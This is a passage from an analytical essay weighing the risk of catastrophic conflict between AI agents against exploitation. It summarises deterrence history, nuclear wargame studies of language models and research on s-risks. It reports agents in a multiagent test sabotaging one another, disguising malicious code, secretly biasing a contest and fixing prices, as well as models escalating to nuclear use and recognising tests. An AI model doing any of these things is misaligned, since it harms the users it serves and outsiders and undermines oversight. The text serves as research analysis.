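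Even a real decline in the number of wars might not have reduced the average loss over time. With Clauset's exponent, raising the size of the largest possible war tenfold roughly triples the average size, so wars would have to become about three times rarer to offset the increase. Spagat and colleagues have good evidence that conventional wars now start less often, but nuclear weapons have raised the upper limit on the size of wars over the same period, and no data set can show how large a nuclear war would be.

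### Nuclear deterrence and near misses

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. One explanation is fear of retaliation, which has the same effect as the higher costs in the table. Spagat and colleagues add that leaders learned from experience. In the Korean War, first the North and then the United States and its allies tried to take the other half of the country, and both attempts ended in catastrophe. Afterwards, the superpowers competed more cautiously. New AI systems might reason their way to the same caution, but the states learned it through disastrous experience.

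The rival explanation to successful deterrence is luck. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) contrast the story of deterrence with a series of disturbing close calls. They counted at least 13 cases of near-use since 1962, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*. But Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been prudent, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

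The two sides disagree mainly about how likely each incident was to end in an explosion, and less about what happened. If each of 13 incidents had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one explosion was about 12%, compared with 1.3% if each had a 0.1% chance. In both cases there would probably have been no explosion, so the absence of one doesn't show which estimate is right. Decades without nuclear war rule out only quite high risks. Even if the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, there would be a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without one.

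Bennett lists thirteen close calls with an accidental or unauthorised detonation and twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered it. Deterrence mainly reduces the second danger, deliberate use. In the table, it eliminated deliberate fighting but did not change the error rate. It may even raise that rate if rivals keep their weapons ready to launch at short notice.

Open Nuclear Network reports a study that asked 110 experts and 41 *superforecasters*, people with strong records in forecasting, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5%. The superforecasters put it at 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace*. Spread over 20 years, 5% is about 0.25% a year, so the experts would expect no such catastrophe in most decades. But a 5% chance of at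 least 10 million deaths still means an expected toll of at least 500,000, which would hardly show in records of ordinary years.

### What could change the odds for AI systems

Nuclear weapons made war more destructive, but people still decided whether to go to war. AI agents could also change who makes that decision, how many rivals there are, how fast they act, and what they can verify about each other.

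Counting the possible pairs of rivals probably exaggerates the danger of adding another power. Two powers form one pair, five form ten, and ten form 45. If every pair independently had a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic war each year, the yearly risk would be 0.1% with two powers, 1% with five and 4.4% with ten. But Clauset points to considerable evidence that pairs of states don't generate wars independently. The number of states has grown greatly since 1823, and his data still fit a constant rate of new wars.

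How the powers are grouped may matter more. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Braumoeller said that international orders, such as the liberal order led by the West, predict conflict much better than any general human progress does. In his book, he finds that these orders mostly keep the peace among their members but make war between rival orders more likely. AI systems that can verify each other's commitments might form similar blocs that are a danger to systems built differently. This is speculation, but a verification method used by only half the world's AI systems could therefore do less good than it seems.

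A single dominant power could claim nearly everything without a war because it would have no equal to fight, so the danger to everyone else would be exploitation. Its rivals would still have reason to attack before it became dominant. Rapid jumps in AI capability could shorten the period in which they might attack, but would also make that period more frightening for those falling behind.

Dominance might not end conflict either. A state is supposed to be the only power within its borders, yet Clauset and colleagues report 191 civil wars since 1946, with an average of about 21,000 battle deaths. The 38 wars between states averaged about 93,000. Civil wars therefore killed slightly more people in total, about 4 million compared with 3.5 million. Central authority does seem to have prevented the very largest wars, since the biggest civil wars tended to subside. If the same were true of AI systems,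 having one dominant power would prevent the extreme conflicts that account for most of the average loss. Nobody knows whether a dominant AI system would resemble a state in this respect, and a cruel one could do as much harm as a war.

Speed affects the risk of conflict mainly through the error rate. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes how two states' cyber agents could drive each other to escalate. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get through defences faster, the defending agent learns that striking back works better than passive defence, and their exchanges eventually cause physical damage. As a precedent, SIPRI cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. If Tertrais is right that prudent people kept nuclear incidents from becoming disasters,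 agents that act before anyone can intervene would remove that protection.

Faster agents also have more chances to make mistakes. If two agents make a dangerous mistake once in a million exchanges, then at 10,000 exchanges a day they will make one about every hundred days. Most of these mistakes would cause no harm, and faster agents could also negotiate more before anybody attacks. The error rate is hard to learn in advance because developers mostly test their agents separately. SIPRI notes that no framework requires or enables laboratories to test how their agents behave with other laboratories' agents.

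Better verification would remove the deliberate fighting in the private-information example, since A would know what B would accept. Its effect on commitments is less certain. A state that watches its rival closely can spot an automatic weapon before it is finished and object, but the rival has more reason to build such a weapon if it knows the other side will see it. Verification is therefore safest if the parties can inspect one another before any of them can make a binding demand. If binding demands come first, verification could raise the probability of a clash.

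### Published probabilities for AI conflict

Nobody seems to have published a probability of catastrophic conflict between AI systems. SIPRI describes ways it could happen without estimating how likely they are, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda treats the likelihood of its scenarios as a research question. The nuclear forecasts can't substitute for such an estimate, because they include wars unrelated to AI and leave out any AI conflict fought without nuclear weapons.

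The probability of a catastrophic conflict could be estimated from several quantities, but the result would depend almost entirely on the least known one, the chance that a given dispute ends in catastrophe. Suppose there is an even chance that several AI systems capable of catastrophic war will exist at the same time, and that if they do, they will have 20 serious disputes. If each dispute has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the overall probability is about 9%. If each has a 0.01% chance, it is 0.1%. Both figures for a single dispute are defensible on present evidence. The higher overall probability exceeds the experts' 5% for nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The lower one is far below it, but conflict between AI systems could still be the larger danger in that case, because it could be much worse than a nuclear war.

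## Testing current models for threats and escalation

Experiments with current models could help us estimate how often a dispute ends in disaster. Researchers can put models into the same dispute many times and count how often one threatens another (t), how often the target gives in (y), and how often the threatener follows through when the target refuses (f). The share of encounters that end in an executed threat is then

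**t × (1 − y) × f.**

Suppose, for illustration, that models make threats in 20% of encounters, targets give in to a quarter of those threats, and the models follow through on half of the threats that are refused. Models would then carry out threats in 7.5% of encounters. Repeating the experiment with newer models or higher stakes would show whether these rates rise or fall.

Rare disasters take many trials to detect. If one dispute in 100 ended in catastrophe, a researcher would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and if the rate were one in 10,000, about 30,000 trials. Few people can afford to run a long simulation that many times, so such simulations are more useful for studying how models get into conflicts than for estimating the odds of the worst ones.

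### Simulated nuclear crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early experiment in which language models played a wargame between invented nations (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated in sudden, unpredictable jumps, and some started arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

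To study how such crises develop, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) lead rival nuclear superpowers through 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. Every turn, each side announced what it intended to do, then chose what it would actually do without seeing the other's choice. There were 30 options, from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. The opponent saw only the result and didn't know it was an accident.

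At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, though mostly on a limited scale. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or beyond | Threat of all-out attack or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

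Claude started no all-out wars in its 14 games, which is weak evidence that it has a firm limit against starting one. A model that started an all-out war in 10% of its games would still have a 23% chance of starting none in 14.

Nuclear threats and attacks rarely worked. In the 268 cases Payne examined, the opponent then reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time after actual nuclear use. If 25% is the chance that a target gives in, a threat is worth making only if the threatener would gain more than three times as much from success as it would lose by carrying the threat out. The 25% rate is just above the 17% threshold in the earlier illustration, where threats are worth making even though most of them fail.

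Even 25% overstates how often the models gave in, because reducing violence isn't the same as making a concession. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. When models backed down, they only reduced their aggression. The mildest option they chose was "Return to Start Line", which they chose 45 times.

This refusal to concede may be partly due to the design of the games. Every game ended with a winner, and Payne notes that the code didn't specify what the states ultimately valued. If the models cared only about winning, no compromise could have suited both sides, and their wars would not count as conflict in the sense used here. The prompts also encouraged boldness. They described one leader as unpredictable, and one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

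### Restraint, deadlines and accidents

Payne's games contain exploitation as well as conflict. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four games against other models despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline. At low levels of escalation, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust, but most of its more violent actions went further than it had announced.

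GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently when it faced a deadline. It won six of eight games against other models, and its median peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to a level above the threat of an all-out attack. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, training that rewards answers human raters like, and that the prospect of certain defeat can override this restraint. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have caused part of the change.

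A careful bargainer might also become more aggressive if it is losing and runs out of time, because a soft policy would then leave it with nothing. In the demand game with damage of 1,000, cutting the soft agent's share from 30% to zero doubles the highest clash probability at which a hard policy is still worthwhile, from 2.8% to 5.7%. A model that is gentle when it has time may therefore become dangerous under a deadline, even if its goals don't change.

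In one of these games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then on the last turn ordered a series of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. A simulated accident turned them into all-out war. GPT-5.2's other all-out war also began with an accident, after it had chosen to issue a final nuclear warning. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

Accidents happened in 86% of the games but usually did not lead to all-out war. The two that did came after GPT-5.2 had already escalated nearly to the top of the scale. The earlier calculation of losses from mistakes assumed that every negotiation had the same 1% chance of an accidental war. In Payne's games, the harm from a mistake depended on how far the sides had already escalated, so an agent could reduce accidental losses by escalating less, even if it made just as many mistakes.

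Payne also concludes that credible threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. This fits Clifton's warning that greater credibility could increase losses, but it is a single game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. The two pairs also faced different scenarios.

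### Asking the same question many times

Jensen and colleagues collected far more data but did not simulate the back-and-forth of a crisis. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises in which a state must decide how far to escalate. In the crisis scenarios, the model advised the state by choosing one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the countries in the scenarios and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

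In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation 58% of the time, more than any other model, but it was also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, at 1.9%. If nuclear strikes do almost all of the damage, Gemini 3.1 Pro could cause the largest average loss.

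All five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis prompts. Even a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would produce five matching answers on only about 44% of prompts. But it would give at least four matching answers on about 84% of prompts, and the actual figure was 67%, so some prompts must have produced much less stable answers than others. An agent this inconsistent is hard to deter or rely on, and those who threaten it may gamble that it will give in.

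The answers also depended on which state the model was advising. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues say this might be strategically appropriate, but their design can't show whether it is. Either way, a test with one principal may not reveal how the same model would act for another.

Some versions of the prompt added that the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models. The two always appeared together, so some of the effect may have come from mentioning the strike rather than from the higher stakes.

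Both this addition and Payne's deadlines mainly made losing worse, which gives any bargainer more reason to fight. Neither experiment held the stake fixed and varied how much damage a war would do. That test would show whether models become more careful as the damage grows relative to the stake, which is the main question in projecting losses from conflict.

### Clashes between working agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of a much more ordinary kind of conflict. Three copies of the same Claude model worked for up to four hours on a shared computer system. Each started with instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and with no information about the others. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

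Anthropic calls the result a turf war. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when the others were only following their own instructions. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own malicious code as someone else's. The conflict resembles one caused by private information, except that an agent could have learned the truth by asking.

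In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fight either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end at all. Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

On this evidence, newer Claude models are much better at ending conflicts but not at avoiding them. Agents built on Anthropic's Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. The winner on a test server can restore the others' access, but if a state's agent disabled a rival's power grid, people might die before it proposed a truce.

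A truce can also leave a principal with nothing. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three programming languages. In one of them, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and took care to hide this. It won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had given them. The agreement ended the fight, as a lottery can when the thing in dispute can't be divided. But the losing agents had accepted a contest that their rival had tried to bias, so some of their users' loss may count as exploitation.

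Agents can also cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Anthropic put three to eight sellers' agents in a pricing game and gave them a private channel. By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used a message board to share ways of breaking into systems, which helped them carry out an attack. The Foundation knows of no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it. A test that counts only fights between agents would miss both the price-fixing and the attack.

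### Whether capability makes models more peaceful

Newer models have not been consistently more or less prone to conflict than older ones. The turf-war results are encouraging, but they cover one company's models in one situation, and those models differ in training as well as capability. Rivera's and Payne's experiments used different games, so we can't compare them directly to find a trend.

Differences between companies' models may matter as much as differences between generations. Payne describes a 2025 tournament he ran with Alloui-Cros, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile opponents. Payne saw striking parallels in his nuclear games, although he used a later generation of models.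 If developers' training choices shape these habits, greater capability alone won't remove them.

Using copies of one model doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In Anthropic's version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which left them all with low scores. Copies may predict each other well and still make the same mistake.

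Success on one test also doesn't ensure good behaviour on another. The New Claw Times, a newsletter, reported in May that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model released since October 2025 had a perfect score on its tests for behaviour such as blackmail and sabotage. Earlier models had behaved that way up to 96% of the time. If the report is accurate, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a perfect score, yet it was one of the worst saboteurs in the turf war. Perhaps it had learned not to sabotage people in situations like those in the tests, without learning to treat other agents the same way.

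### Objections to scenario tests

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that experiments of this kind can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave, partly because they rarely show why a model cooperated or fought. A model may keep the peace because it values peace, or because it isn't competent enough to see what it could gain by attacking. In the second case, a more capable model might attack, so a good result may give false reassurance.

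The Foundation also describes current models as not very strategic. That seems less true of the models in Payne's games, which planned deceptions and reasoned about their reputations. But the causes of the models' behaviour are still unexplained. If GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training to be helpful and harmless, as Payne suspects, we can infer little from it about an agent that a defence ministry has trained to win. The Foundation makes a similar point about current models' tendencies in general.

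Small changes in wording can also affect models' responses more than the strategic situation does. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The crisis was the same in both languages, so a rate measured only in English would reflect the effect of the prompt as much as the model's own tendencies.

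A model may also recognise that it is in a test. The Prisoner's Dilemma probably appears many times in its training data, and an invented nuclear crisis doesn't look much like ordinary work. This could bias the results either way. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, or it may use nuclear weapons freely because it treats the crisis as a game. In the second case, the high rate of nuclear use that Payne found could greatly overstate how often the same models would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government.

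The scenarios are also remote from current uses. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is more likely to influence such a decision by drafting the options that officials consider, which is closer to the multiple-choice questions than to Payne's games. The turf war is more realistic, since agents already share computer systems, but its stakes are much lower. Testing can also cause harm outside a simulation. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent pressured a real person.

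### Measuring abilities and tendencies separately

The Foundation proposes studying how particular properties of agents affect the outcome when they interact, and separately measuring how strongly a given model has each property. Several of the listed properties matter for conflict, such as spite, patience, skill at coercion, and the ability to make believable promises. The list also includes exploitability, so the same tests could cover both dangers.

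Each property can be an ability or a tendency. A model may be able to make effective threats but rarely do so, and a different prompt or further training might change the tendency without changing the ability. Testing one property at a time also lets researchers use many different tasks, some of which a model would struggle to recognise as tests.

An Anthropic experiment shows what such a test could look like. A Claude agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could discover this only by noticing that the scout's reports contradicted the others'. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept making the right choice about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The ability to detect an unreliable source should protect an agent from dishonest sellers. It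 might also help in a crisis, where an agent has to judge whether a threat is a bluff.

Predicting how an encounter will end from a set of measured properties is harder, because changing one property may change the others. In the illustration at the start of this section, 7.5% of encounters ended in an executed threat. If training made models half as likely to follow through, the share would fall to 3.75%. But targets might then take threats less seriously, and if they gave in 10% of the time instead of 25%, the share would rise to 4.5%. Threateners might respond by making fewer threats, which would lower the share, so a test of follow-through alone wouldn't be enough to predict the final result.

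The Foundation acknowledges that if researchers leave out or badly define an important property, their earlier results may lose much of their value. It therefore sees full scenarios as a useful check. Researchers could measure two models' patience, honesty and willingness to carry out threats, predict how a crisis between them would end, and then run the scenario to test the prediction. A failed prediction would show that something was missing from the list of properties.

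The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test one such component, whether models make commitments that rule out better remedies later. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* concerns *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies. An agent that has irreversibly bound itself to fight if its demand fails may be unable to adopt such a change. The tests would check whether models recommend such commitments, fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one is clearly advisable, or make obvious errors when reasoning about one. They would also check whether a model with enough time and the right tools looks for alternatives before it commits.

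DiGiovanni plans to start with simple conversations, move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents, and eventually use complex simulations, including Payne's. This could show whether a bad commitment in a short conversation predicts a bad one in a crisis.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has not yet published results from these tests. Its *Research* page lists the agenda and a guide to carrying out the tests among its work for 2026, but no findings. The guide's announcement, *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, mentions some early attempts and invites others to help with the next steps. The agenda gives one preliminary example and the informal observation that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining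 prompts, and he isn't sure how well the evidence will apply to future systems.

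## Deciding which risk deserves more work

Nobody knows how likely a catastrophic conflict between AI systems is, but we can work out how likely it would have to be to outweigh exploitation. Suppose, as an illustration, that agents handle $1 trillion of purchases a year and lose an average of 2% of that to better bargainers. Their users lose $20 billion a year. A conflict that cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, would match that loss if it had a 0.02% chance of happening each year, or one in 5,000. In general, the two expected losses are equal when the yearly chance of conflict is

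**value handled × share lost / damage from the conflict.**

| Change to the illustration | Yearly loss from exploitation | Damage from a conflict | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | $100 trillion | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
| Agents handle $10 trillion | $200 billion | $100 trillion | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| Agents lose 12% | $120 billion | $100 trillion | 0.12% (about 1 in 830) |
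| The conflict does a tenth of the damage | $20 billion | $10 trillion | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| The conflict does ten times the damage | $20 billion | $1,000 trillion | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) |
| Only a tenth of users' losses count | $2 billion | $100 trillion | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) |

The last row is from society's point of view, so it leaves out most of the $20 billion as a transfer. Someone who objects to such transfers would count more of it.

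Exploitation in shopping can't make the threshold very high. Even if agents lost half of everything they spent, the threshold would be only 0.5%. The earlier projections for US online shopping in 2030, of $600 million to $30 billion a year, give thresholds between 0.0006% and 0.03%.

A yearly chance of 0.02% adds up to about 1% over 50 years. If we value each life at $10 million, a war that kills 10 million people does $100 trillion of damage. For a nuclear catastrophe of at least that size, the forecasts described earlier come to about 0.25% a year from experts and 0.05% from superforecasters. Conflict between AI agents would therefore reach the break-even point if it were 8% as likely as the experts think such a catastrophe is, or 40% as likely as the superforecasters think it is. Neither seems far-fetched once agents negotiate for armed states, although there is no direct evidence for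 either.

### Giving suffering more weight

Money is a poor measure of a war's worst effects. Suppose half of the $100 trillion stands for lost property and output, and half for suffering. Someone who thinks the usual valuations undervalue suffering can multiply the second half by a moral weight. With a weight of 10, the conflict counts as $550 trillion, and the break-even chance falls to about 0.0036%. With a weight of 100, it falls to about 0.0004%.

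The same weight has to apply to suffering caused by exploitation, because a family that overpays may be unable to pay its rent. If suffering makes up 1% of the $20 billion, a weight of 100 roughly doubles the total cost of exploitation, and the break-even chance rises from 0.0004% to 0.0008%. Caring more about suffering therefore favours work on conflict only if suffering makes up a larger share of the harm from conflict than of the harm from exploitation. It would add nothing to the estimated harm of a conflict that destroyed only empty data centres.

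### Why executed threats might be the worst case

Researchers who study s-risks think that some conflicts could be far worse than any sum of money suggests. Their argument begins with what a threatener chooses to threaten. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, and she demands $1,000 from him not to press it. If she can commit to following through, the threat is profitable on average as long as Bob has more than a one-in-three chance of giving in. If he refuses and she presses the button, together they lose $10,500 over a demand for $1,000.

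Alice threatens Bob's money because he cares about it. Suppose he cared much more about other people's welfare, and Alice could easily make thousands of people miserable. Threatening them would then give her more leverage than threatening his money, even if she had nothing against them. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor apply the same reasoning to future conflicts, in which an uncompassionate side could extort concessions from a compassionate one by threatening to cause terrible suffering.

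A threat can give even an indifferent AI a reason to cause suffering. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, points out that most goals an AI might have don't involve suffering. An AI that only wanted to build factories might take people's land, but it would gain nothing from their misery. However, if a more compassionate system would hand over resources to prevent that misery, the factory builder could gain by threatening to cause it. If it had committed itself to carrying out the threat and the other system refused, it would cause suffering that neither of them wanted.

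The scale of harm could be enormous if civilisation spreads through space or creates huge numbers of digital minds, though philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer. Suppose two AI systems dispute a region of space that could support 100 billion good lives. A war that ruined the region would prevent those lives. If one system instead carried out a threat to fill the region with 100 billion lives of extreme suffering, the good lives would be lost and the terrible ones added. This is twice as bad as the war for someone who thinks one good life makes up for one terrible life, and 101 times as bad for someone who thinks it takes 100 good lives.

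The claim that executed threats are far worse than lost resources depends heavily on a moral judgement about how to weigh suffering against happiness. It could also hold for someone who values the two equally, if creating intense suffering took far fewer resources than creating intense happiness. A threatener trying to do as much harm as possible might well look for the method that uses the fewest resources.

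In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann counts threats as an important form of *agential* s-risk, in which someone causes suffering on purpose. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 overview of its work said that several agential s-risks were among the largest s-risks in expectation, and that making powerful AI systems more cooperative was one of the most promising ways to reduce them.

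Always giving in to threats would not remove the danger, because suffering can also be *incidental*, a by-product. Some farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because it makes meat cheaper, and the owners of a future economy might treat digital workers just as badly if that were efficient. A compassionate system that surrendered its resources to every threatener would give more control over the future to those who don't care about suffering. Exploitation could therefore lead to an s-risk too, though more slowly.

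### What the argument assumes

Even if executed threats could cause suffering on this scale, it doesn't follow that preventing them should be anyone's priority. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, lists the further assumptions needed: that we should focus on the long-term future, that avoiding severe suffering should take priority over goals such as a flourishing civilisation, and that the best way to reduce suffering is to prevent particularly bad outcomes.

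DiGiovanni gives two reasons to focus on the worst outcomes. First, if nothing goes terribly wrong, future people may be willing and able to eliminate familiar causes of suffering such as disease and poverty, so those problems are less urgent. Second, the universe probably contains little suffering compared with what advanced technology could produce, so there is more to gain from avoiding a catastrophe than from improving a typical future. Someone who expects today's kinds of suffering to last, or who sees no way to influence the catastrophes, would reasonably work on poverty or factory farming instead.

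The priority given to preventing suffering can be absolute or a matter of degree. Some philosophers hold that no amount of happiness can justify certain kinds of suffering. On that view, such suffering has infinite moral weight, so the break-even chance of a conflict that involves it is practically zero. A milder view holds that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally, and may care more about making a good future likely.

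People who are unsure which view is right still have to divide their effort. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a view with a weight of 1 and a 10% chance to a suffering-focused view with a weight of 100. The average weight is 10.9, and nearly all of it comes from the view they think is probably wrong. They could instead imagine a parliament in which each moral view has votes in proportion to its probability. The suffering-focused view would then get perhaps a tenth of the effort. Althaus and Gloor suggest this model and argue that it would give suffering reduction many votes. It seems better than averaging, because one extreme view can't determine the whole decision.

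### Tiny probabilities

Baumann (2017) rejects the objection that this is a form of *Pascal's wager*, in which enormous stakes supposedly outweigh a negligible probability. He argues that the probability of s-risks isn't negligible, because they could come about in many unrelated ways, including some nobody has thought of, and because technology combined with indifference has already produced factory farming. He also accepts that s-risks might not be many orders of magnitude larger than present-day suffering, so his argument doesn't rely on astronomical numbers. If an s-risk involved 1,000 times as much suffering as exists today, a 0.1% chance of it would match present suffering in expectation.

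The number of possible routes matters only if the routes are independent. Twenty independent routes with a 0.1% chance each give a total of about 2%. But if each of those chances is conditional on civilisation spreading through space, and the chance of that is only 10%, the total falls to about 0.2%.

Several things must also happen together for a threat to be carried out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that several extremely powerful AI systems will exist at the same time, and a 50% chance that at least one of them will care about suffering. If there is then a 10% chance that another system threatens to create suffering, and a 10% chance that it carries out the threat, the overall chance is 0.25%. If the last two figures are 1% each, it is 0.0025%. A danger tends to look likely when many routes to it are listed and unlikely when many required steps are listed, so neither list is a good substitute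 for evidence about how systems behave.

### Unknowable effects

A harder problem is that we may not know whether work on conflict does good or harm, which philosophers call *cluelessness*. Research on verification, for example, could help AI systems make peace or make more credible threats. Suppose we know only that such research would change the yearly chance of a $100 trillion conflict by an amount between a 0.002 percentage point decrease and a 0.001 point increase. Its expected effect is then between a benefit of $2 billion and a loss of $1 billion a year. We could take the midpoint and value the research at $500 million a year, but that treats the two ends of the range as equally credible, and we may have no grounds for that.

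DiGiovanni's partial answer is that some states of the world, once entered, may last for a very long time. If an AI could prevent anyone from changing its goals, we would only have to predict how our actions affect those goals in the near future, not everything that happens in the following million years. We could also leave later generations in a better position to act on what they learn. But we would still need to know which lasting states are dangerous and what would help our successors.

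By contrast, *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé, 2025), a paper listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that we can set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In one version of the method, we ignore each person for whom we can't tell which option would be better, and choose what is best for everyone else. In the other, we look for the largest groups for which we can tell which option would be better, and choose what is best for them.

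A donor might have to choose between paying for public tests of shopping agents and paying for research on AI threats. The tests would save a million users about $20 each. The research might help or harm vast numbers of future beings, and the donor has no idea which. Under bracketing, the donor should leave those beings out of the decision and pay for the tests. The paper concludes that its approach favours work on the near term over work on the distant future. This objection comes from people close to the Center. Clifton directed it until January 2025, and DiGiovanni leads its research on bargaining.

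Bracketing can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, and the first version can recommend an option that is worse than the alternative whatever happens. But the paper argues that an agent using a suitable form of bracketing over time can't be led through a series of choices that leaves it worse off.

Even if we accept bracketing, it weakens the s-risk argument much more than the argument about money. A war between AI agents ten years from now would kill people who are alive today. We may be able to tell that some measures, such as requiring human approval before an agent launches weapons, would make those people safer. Conflict can therefore remain a priority for someone who thinks the distant future is too uncertain to guide our choices.

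### Whether losing control of AI is a bigger danger

Another risk that competes for attention is *loss of control*, in which AI systems pursue their own aims and people can no longer stop them. An AI that doesn't care about people seems much more likely than one that deliberately makes them suffer, and most technical safety research addresses the indifferent kind more directly. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that work on catastrophic conflict is more clearly important for people who prioritize avoiding suffering than for others concerned with the long-term future.

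The choice depends heavily on how bad each outcome is judged to be. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10%, and the chance of an executed threat that causes vast suffering is 0.1%. If the same amount of extra work would reduce either chance by the same percentage, executed threats deserve that work only if they are more than 100 times as bad as losing control. If the work would reduce the chance of an executed threat by a percentage ten times as large, the threshold falls to ten times as bad.

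The Center replies that conflict matters even to people who give no special weight to suffering. Conflict could wipe out humanity, make other catastrophes more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation achieves far less than it could have. These seem good reasons to include conflict in a general safety programme, but not to make it the top priority.

Preventing extinction could also increase suffering, because it raises the chance of a future in which people can suffer. Althaus and Gloor compare it to buying lottery tickets for every possible future, including the terrible ones. By their reckoning, someone who would accept one unit of suffering for every 100 units of happiness should want humanity to survive only if the future is expected to contain more than 100 times as much happiness as suffering. They report that some notable members of the effective altruism movement expect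 a million times as much happiness as suffering, a ratio Althaus and Gloor consider much too high. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Knutsson, 2025) likewise examines the risks together, partly because measures against one may increase another.

People concerned about extinction counter that if humanity survives, our descendants can think harder about ethics and act on what they discover. DiGiovanni answers that the futures with the most suffering also tend to be ones in which human values have lost their influence, so survival wouldn't give anyone the chance to correct them. This answer works for AI takeover, but it is less convincing for ordinary wars, after which surviving humans could still change course.

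### Whether capable or aligned systems would solve the problem anyway

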